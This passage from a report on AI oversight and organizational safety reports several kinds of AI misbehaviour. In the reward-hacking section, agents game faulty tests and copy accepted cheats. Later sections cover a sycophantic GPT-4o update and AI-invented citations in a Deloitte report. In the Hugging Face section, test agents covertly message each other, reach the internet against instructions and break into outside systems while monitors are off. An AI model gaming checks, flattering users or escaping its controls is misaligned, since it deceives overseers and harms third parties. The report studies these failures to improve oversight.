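- **The pharmacist is able to act.** They have the skill and authority to overrule the system, and are willing to use them.
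- **An intervention is feasible.** There is time to change the dose, and a safe alternative exists.

Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases. A third kind enforces laws and contracts. For example, a pharmacist who checks an AI system's doses can stop one bad dose, but may see too few patients to notice that the system overdoses people with failing kidneys. Someone who reviews a month of overruled doses from the whole hospital can notice this pattern if the pharmacists record why they overruled the system.

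This reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown that organizations which follow the framework have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other, which is useful to know before launch. But the framework doesn't refute Green, since its definition of effective oversight also requires harm to become less likely or less severe. The remaining disagreement is whether an organization must prove that its oversight reduces harm before it starts using the system. Planted errors make such a requirement practical, because a hospital can test its pharmacists on false recommendations before any patient depends on their checks.

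### When rejecting a bad output doesn't stop it

Reviewing cases one by one assumes that a rejected mistake does no further harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to cheat, for instance by writing code that just returned the answer the test expected, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

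In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. Some of them might have cheated without an example, since 33% of team agents cheated with an empty record when their instructions said that code passing the tests would be accepted. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

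Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record didn't label the cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after a second warning. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

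These experiments covered only programming problems, mostly used one OpenAI model and usually began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they don't show how often cheating starts by itself in a company's agents. They do show that a reviewer can judge each output correctly and still fail to contain a problem. The doctors caught at best a third of the planted errors. A human reviewer who caught the same share of cheats would mark the other two-thirds as accepted, and agents copy accepted cheats most readily.

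When agents share work, someone therefore has to monitor the group as well as individual outputs, such as by counting how many agents use the same trick. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected work from the shared record also seems sensible, though nobody tested it in these experiments. Starting again with a fresh agent may help too. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

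### Which tasks suit human review

Human review suits tasks where the reviewer can check the output against an independent record instead of judging whether it sounds right. An airline employee can compare a chatbot's answer with the policy page, and an accounts clerk can compare a bank account number with the one the supplier confirmed by telephone. If no such record exists, reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as the dermatologists did, although this loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

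It also suits work that people do better than the AI, such as the bird photographs, and probably drafting. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI worked significantly better for creating content than for choosing between fixed options, perhaps because the AI can fill in routine parts while a person supplies the knowledge. Dividing a task may work better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts, but they were comparing different experiments, so this doesn't prove that the division caused the better results. An invoice company could have its staff handle all invoices from new suppliers and let the AI handle those from familiar ones.

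Human review works poorly when errors are rare and look like correct outputs, or when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer and the reviewer has no extra information. Checking a random sample and adding up the errors over several days will reveal more about such a system than asking someone to approve every output. Some systems also act too fast for a person to review, or in ways that nobody understands in time. Manheim and Homewood cite AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often can't foresee. They consider real-time review of such changes meaningless, but automated tests can still catch some faults.

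An agent that takes hundreds of small actions needs firm limits on what it may do, and a person should decide only the few that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. If reviewers also keep missing planted errors in those decisions, and no test or limit would prevent the harm, the organization should give the system a narrower job or not use it.

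## What do well-documented failures show about management?

Experiments can measure how often people miss an error, but not what managers do after someone notices one. Letters, internal messages and official filings about four failures between 2023 and 2026 show who knew about a problem and when. One failure happened at the self-driving car company Cruise, one at the consulting firm Deloitte and two at OpenAI. Most of these records come from the companies or from lawyers they hired, so they are detailed but not impartial.

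### Cruise, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved forward to find a safer place to stop.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise filed the firm's report with a state commission (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview regulators or examine whether the cars were safe.

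Evidence of the dragging reached Cruise that night. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path. One of the remote operators watching the taxi later recalled seeing and hearing bumps, but Cruise apparently did not interview the operators until October 10. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was notified until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from other data and posted his conclusion at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees.

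More than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. But the executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. They decided not to add the dragging to the company's public statement, and staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise planned to play the full video to regulators and wait for questions. Wood had internet problems at most of the meetings. Nobody from Cruise raised the dragging, and officials asked about it at only one of the four meetings.

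Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and found that nobody had taken charge of disclosing the facts.

The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, could have stopped the cars. On the afternoon of October 3, safety and engineering staff asked them whether to ground the fleet until engineers had a fix. Vogt and West decided not to because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event. That evening they disbanded the crisis team. Driverless service in California continued until October 24, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, complaining that it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

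Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems on November 2, according to the technology blogger Luu's notes on the investigation. By mid-December, much of its senior leadership had left. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise, and that the company had offered the state $75,000 instead of a possible fine of $1.5 million.

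Quinn Emanuel recommended a smaller crisis team, led by one person, that would stay in place until a crisis was over. It also wanted a lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer to approve every accident report. Cruise had left these reports mainly to a paralegal, and two of the three it sent to federal regulators about this accident omitted the dragging.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable model, 2025

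On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault known as sycophancy. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* describes a new training signal, based on users' feedback, that had probably made the problem worse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

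OpenAI later explained that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that the release process included no test for it. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company went ahead because of the users' ratings. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers' impressions.

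The user trial also measured the wrong thing. People often like a model that agrees with them, so the fault itself could have raised the model's ratings, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. If 52% of users preferred the flattering version, chance could easily explain the result in a trial of 100 users, but in a trial of 10,000 it would look like strong evidence that the flattering version was better.

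OpenAI responded quickly to complaints. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback on Monday, three days after the update. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, and introduced an extra "alpha" testing phase.

### Deloitte Australia, 2025

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The 237-page report appeared on the department's website in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited nonexistent research papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

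In a letter to the government that September, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The department had agreed to a different use of AI, analyzing computer code. Nobody seems to have warned Deloitte about these citations before publication, but the firm had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

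In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department, and its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters are hard to reconcile, unless staff reviewed the citations without looking them up. The firm needs a better procedure if staff did the required review and still missed the errors, but if they skipped it, the firm needs someone to make sure that staff follow the existing procedure.

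Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted news outlets to the false references. On August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four of them. Deloitte investigated and confirmed that AI had introduced errors. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* include a further query from the newspaper about court cases, sent five days after the first. The department published a corrected version on October 3, six weeks after the first query.

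Deloitte had to refund part of its fee but maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. In November, Fortune (2025) reported on fabricated research in another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada.

A reviewer could easily have caught these errors by looking up each reference in a library catalogue or court database. If a report has 150 references and each takes four minutes to check, one person could check them all in ten hours. If a tenth of them were false, a random sample of 20 would have an almost 90% chance of including at least one false reference.

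### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they had found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Its staff had seen signs of this weeks earlier:

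| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using a message board during a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service, and took it offline |
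| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not notice |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16, and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it again in June. The company also concedes that some early signals "should have" led to a faster response, though in a technical report published the same day it wrote only that they "could have".

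OpenAI also supervised the tests only lightly. It used monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents. It did not use them on these tests, and it left out other safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company has since improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. The events of June 27 also showed that an alert alone doesn't stop anything.

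A new rule deals with that problem more directly. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on June 27, and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have needed evidence that it was false to keep the test running. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

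Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Incidents like these preceded the White House Accord.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles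 it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The state and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI found out. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its security alert of July 19 came first, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

METR's investigation can't settle such questions. Three researchers spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. The Decoder reports that METR wants thorough investigations of future incidents to include staff interviews and complete records of what the agents did.

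### Why an ignored warning proves less than it seems

In three of these cases, people inside the company had seen something wrong before the harm was over. People study these cases because they ended badly, and even a very good team will sometimes dismiss a warning that turns out to matter, so better managers might not have listened either.

Suppose a security team gets 1,000 alerts in a year, five of which point to a real danger. The team stops work for ten alerts, including four of those five, and dismisses the other 990. That is an excellent record, but when the fifth danger leads to a disaster, investigators will find an alert that staff had read and dismissed, and nobody will write a report about the four disasters the team prevented.

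To judge OpenAI's on-call staff fairly, an outsider would therefore need to know how many alerts like the one on June 27 they received and how many they dismissed. OpenAI's accounts include neither number. The figure of 80 losses of control has a similar weakness, because the complaint doesn't compare it with the number of tests or describe how serious each loss was.

Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned at Cruise is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. He bases this on impression rather than measurement. If he is right, Cruise's habits alone can't explain why it failed when others did not, though other companies might respond just as badly to an accident.

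Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended rated that ending more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. The best protection against this bias is to look at what people knew and wrote at the time.

By that standard, the evidence against Cruise's executives is strong, because they already knew that one of their cars had dragged someone when they refused to ground the fleet. OpenAI's staff knew less on June 27, but they had traced the alert to agents that were communicating in a way nobody had intended. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o are much weaker evidence, because OpenAI described them only after users had complained, and testers may well feel that something is "slightly" off about many versions that turn out to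 be harmless.

### Would continuous oversight have helped?

At Cruise, continuous oversight would probably not have prevented the accident. A human driver caused the first collision, and the taxi then moved forward because engineers had programmed it to pull over after a crash it classified as minor. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles, so managers could not have seen a rising injury rate beforehand. There may have been other warning signs, since federal regulators also opened an inquiry into three earlier incidents involving pedestrians.

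Better oversight would probably have shortened the three weeks in which the cars kept running with a known fault. One injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate as low as about one in 200 million miles or as high as one in 900,000. Vogt therefore had too little evidence to call the accident an edge case, and someone with the authority to stop the cars could reasonably have done so until engineers understood the fault. Putting a single person in charge would also have made regulators more likely to hear about the dragging on the first day.

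In the GPT-4o case, a test for sycophancy would probably have prevented the release, so the case is stronger evidence for better approval before launch than for oversight afterwards. But attention to users' complaints did limit the harm. OpenAI began its rollback within three days, whereas the faults in Anthropic's servers later that year lasted for weeks. Sycophancy was easier to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations and users described the same symptom.

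Monitoring Deloitte's report after publication would have made little difference, except perhaps to get it corrected sooner. Somebody needed to look up the references before the firm delivered it. However, a firm that writes many reports could check a random sample of references from all of them every month. This might reveal, before an outsider noticed, that staff were skipping the required checks, and it would show whether the Australian report was an exception.

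The Hugging Face break-in is the best case for continuous oversight, because the danger developed over weeks and staff noticed it several times. Stopping the tests on June 27 would probably have delayed the break-in, but might not have prevented it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the agents were online again by July 8, one day after the tests resumed. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the agents were doing. If the team that saw the message board in May had told the leaders who handled the July incident, those leaders would have had a good reason to pause the tests longer, and the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face that week.

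## Can organizations keep up their oversight under pressure?

At both Cruise and OpenAI, staff noticed a danger but work continued. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent accidents in very complex systems or only postpone them. Companies that build the most advanced AI models have an additional problem, because each expects its competitors to gain whenever it slows down to check something.

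### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that nobody can stop a fault from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely harms another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for its operators to understand.

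Perrow did, however, blame serious management failures for the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

In the theory, managers face a dilemma, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies to AI. Centralizing a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralizing it does the reverse. For example, if a company ran all its AI agents through one approval service, staff would have fewer combinations to understand, but a fault in that service would affect every agent at once. If each department ran its own agents, faults would spread less, but nobody would know how the agents interacted.

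*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's argument that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents, because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have goals besides safety and are racing one another.

Managers can loosen some of this coupling. For example, a company can hold its AI agent's payments for a day so that staff have time to find a false one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of ordinary software, in which a badly formatted update to a security tool stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Releasing the update to a few machines first would probably have contained the damage.

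### Organizations with few accidents

Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organizations that had few accidents despite running dangerous technology, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) explains the five habits that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew from this research in 1999. The fifth is now known as deference to expertise.

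| Principle | What people do | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They study near misses and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough | A hospital investigates a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught as thoroughly as one that reached a patient |
| Reluctance to simplify | They consider several explanations and consult people with different training | When complaints about a chatbot rise, investigators check its servers and documents before putting the rise down to chance |
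| Sensitivity to operations | A small group always knows what the system is doing | Someone watches how many scans reach an algorithm each day, as well as its yearly accuracy |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise handling surprises | Accounts staff rehearse a day without the AI that reads invoices |
| Deference to expertise | The person who knows most decides, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt the work | An on-call engineer can stop a test without asking an executive |

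*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) suggests building the same habits into teams of AI agents that write code. For instance, designers could let a subordinate agent refuse an unsafe instruction from the agent in charge. They could also reward agents most when the whole program runs, and less for each step along the way. Xian and colleagues have not tested these proposals.

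Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of the total. A careful team could check each alarm before acting, but a police officer couldn't do so if a body camera raised the same alarm during a confrontation with an armed person.

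Dietterich also wants AI systems to watch the people who work with them for signs of complacency or overconfidence, and to be able to halt operations. This would add another complex part to the system, and Perrow distrusted safeguards that add complexity.

### Where the two theories disagree

Both sides accept that good management reduces accidents. Suppose better habits cut a plant's chance of a major accident from 5% a year to 1%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident falls from 92% to about 40%. A high reliability researcher could call this a great success, while Perrow could reply that an accident is still quite likely.

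High reliability researchers and Perrow disagree more seriously about safeguards. The researchers favour backups and overlapping checks, while Perrow thought each addition creates new ways for a system to fail. They also disagree about whether an organization can stay attentive for decades when its leaders have other goals and its staff have reasons to hide mistakes. These disagreements affect whether to use a technology whose worst accident would be intolerable. High reliability theory suggests running it with great care, but Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power.

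The evidence on both sides is weak. Perrow relied on studies of accidents, and his theory is hard to refute because it doesn't specify when an accident must happen. The high reliability researchers observed a few organizations closely, but chose them for their good records, which may have been partly due to luck. A plant with a 5% yearly chance of an accident has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one.

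In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour high reliability theory, but Sagan found so many near misses that he judged Perrow's theory the better explanation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them in time.

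The organizations in the high reliability studies also had advantages that AI companies lack. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same landings with the same equipment, and a mistake can kill the people who make it. AI developers replace their main products every few months, and most of the harm from their mistakes falls on others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) therefore argues that AI developers need to go beyond the best practices of high reliability organizations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes one way to start, which is to require specific documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of checks in safety research.

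### How a tolerated fault becomes the standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged such rings on earlier flights, and NASA and its contractor had come to accept the damage.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers lowered the standard without setting out to. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, they took this as evidence that this much damage was acceptable and judged the next flight by the new standard. But a safe return was weak evidence. If damaged rings had caused a disaster on 1 flight in 25, the chance of ten such flights in a row all returning safely would still have been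 66%.

The alarm threshold on an AI system can drift in the same way. Suppose a company uses AI to read invoices, and every quarter it resets what it counts as a normal error rate to match the previous quarter's results. If the true rate rises by a tenth each quarter, no quarter looks much worse than the last, so the alarm probably won't go off. But after two years the error rate has risen from 2% to 4.3%. The company can prevent this by also comparing each quarter with the rate it accepted at launch, and by making a named manager responsible for any change to that figure.

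Organizations can also change a test that gives an unwelcome result. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run by depositors that destroyed it.

Normalization of deviance may also explain OpenAI's weak response to its agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. But different teams saw the board in May and June, so poor communication could explain the response equally well.

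### Speaking up

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studies psychological safety, employees' ability to raise a concern or admit a mistake without fear of punishment or humiliation. At a workshop recorded by the National Academies, she said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people quiet. She advised leaders to make discussion of risk routine, to encourage questions and ask their own, and to show appreciation for negative feedback as well as positive.

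Specialists may also misunderstand one another. Edmondson said people from different fields seldom discuss how their jargon, status and time frames differ, so they make false assumptions about what others know. Melissa Valentine of Stanford gave the example of data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their project team. They had to compromise on methods of analysis they considered important.

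In a 1996 study, Edmondson found that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt freer to report them. A 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company linked psychological safety to more learning and better performance. But as Kroll and colleagues point out, research in this area has measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

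Appointing someone to object is not enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality. Even sincere objections may change nothing, as when engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold and Cruise's safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet. Kroll and colleagues think a warning is more likely to prevent harm if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument each time.

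Large internet companies use error budgets to make this kind of agreement about outages. If a service is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is stable. Executives can often override the rule, but they then have the burden of taking part in a formal review. Error budgets last because outages also hurt the company. Where safety conflicts with a company's own interests, Kroll and colleagues think that outside forces such as regulation have to hold it to its commitments.

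### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern.

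In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But it said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

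Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy. The new version has public goals that Anthropic grades itself against, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

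The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI laboratories were worthless. They have a point, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before its models reached the levels where that was most likely. Anthropic's argument about competitors is also reasonable, since less careful companies might build the same models if it stopped. But every company can make that argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

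Criticism of Anthropic grew during the autumn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Days later, when the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

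On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

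Amodei answers the critics by arguing that a careful leading company can raise standards for the rest of the industry. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he now wants laws that slow the whole industry and limit recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed his calls for guardrails.

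Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow down without an order from a regulator. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise may have had other causes, or investors may have thought the delay would cost little.

Six weeks is also short compared with the time saved by faster AI development. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If a model that used to take 12 months to develop now takes six, a six-week delay lengthens that to about seven and a half months. Anthropic also set its own safety standard for resuming and will judge whether it has met it. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop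 the next one, but Anthropic's trial of the idea will last 14 days.

### How outsiders rate the companies

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes grades for leading AI companies. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the purpose as creating reputational pressure to offset the pressure of competition. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. These are some of the results, alongside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

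| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | F |

None of the nine companies in the 2026 edition scored above a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators in six areas, and that the companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks. The 2025 edition covered only seven companies, so small changes between the years may mean little.

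The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey that four companies did not answer. Three of those four got an F, so the grades partly measure openness. A company that worked carefully in secret would probably score badly, and one with good published policies could score well even if its staff ignored them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. OpenAI ranked second in the index less than two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether a bad grade makes a company change anything.

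### What keeps attention from fading

In aviation, people can report their own mistakes without much fear of punishment. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Kroll and colleagues see such systems as a way to protect people who report problems while ensuring that their reports have consequences for the organization. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training also improved, so nobody knows how much the reports contributed.

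The US Navy gives people outside a submarine project the authority to hold it back. It began its SUBSAFE program after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Under the program, managers responsible for cost and schedule can't overrule the engineers who set the safety requirements, and auditors check the work. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues note that the Navy had shortened the Scorpion's overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service faster, though the cause of its loss is still disputed. The improvement is too large to be chance, but the submarines also changed greatly.

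Governments may soon have similar authority over AI developers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim and colleagues, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. Such authority helps only if officials use it quickly. At another of the National Academies workshops, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said that US regulators took eight years to enforce safety measures against Facebook.

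The strongest evidence is for outside inspection, although it comes from other industries. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar, uninspected ones. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The random choice makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already more careful.

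Inspectors are more honest when the company they inspect doesn't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the auditors' readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

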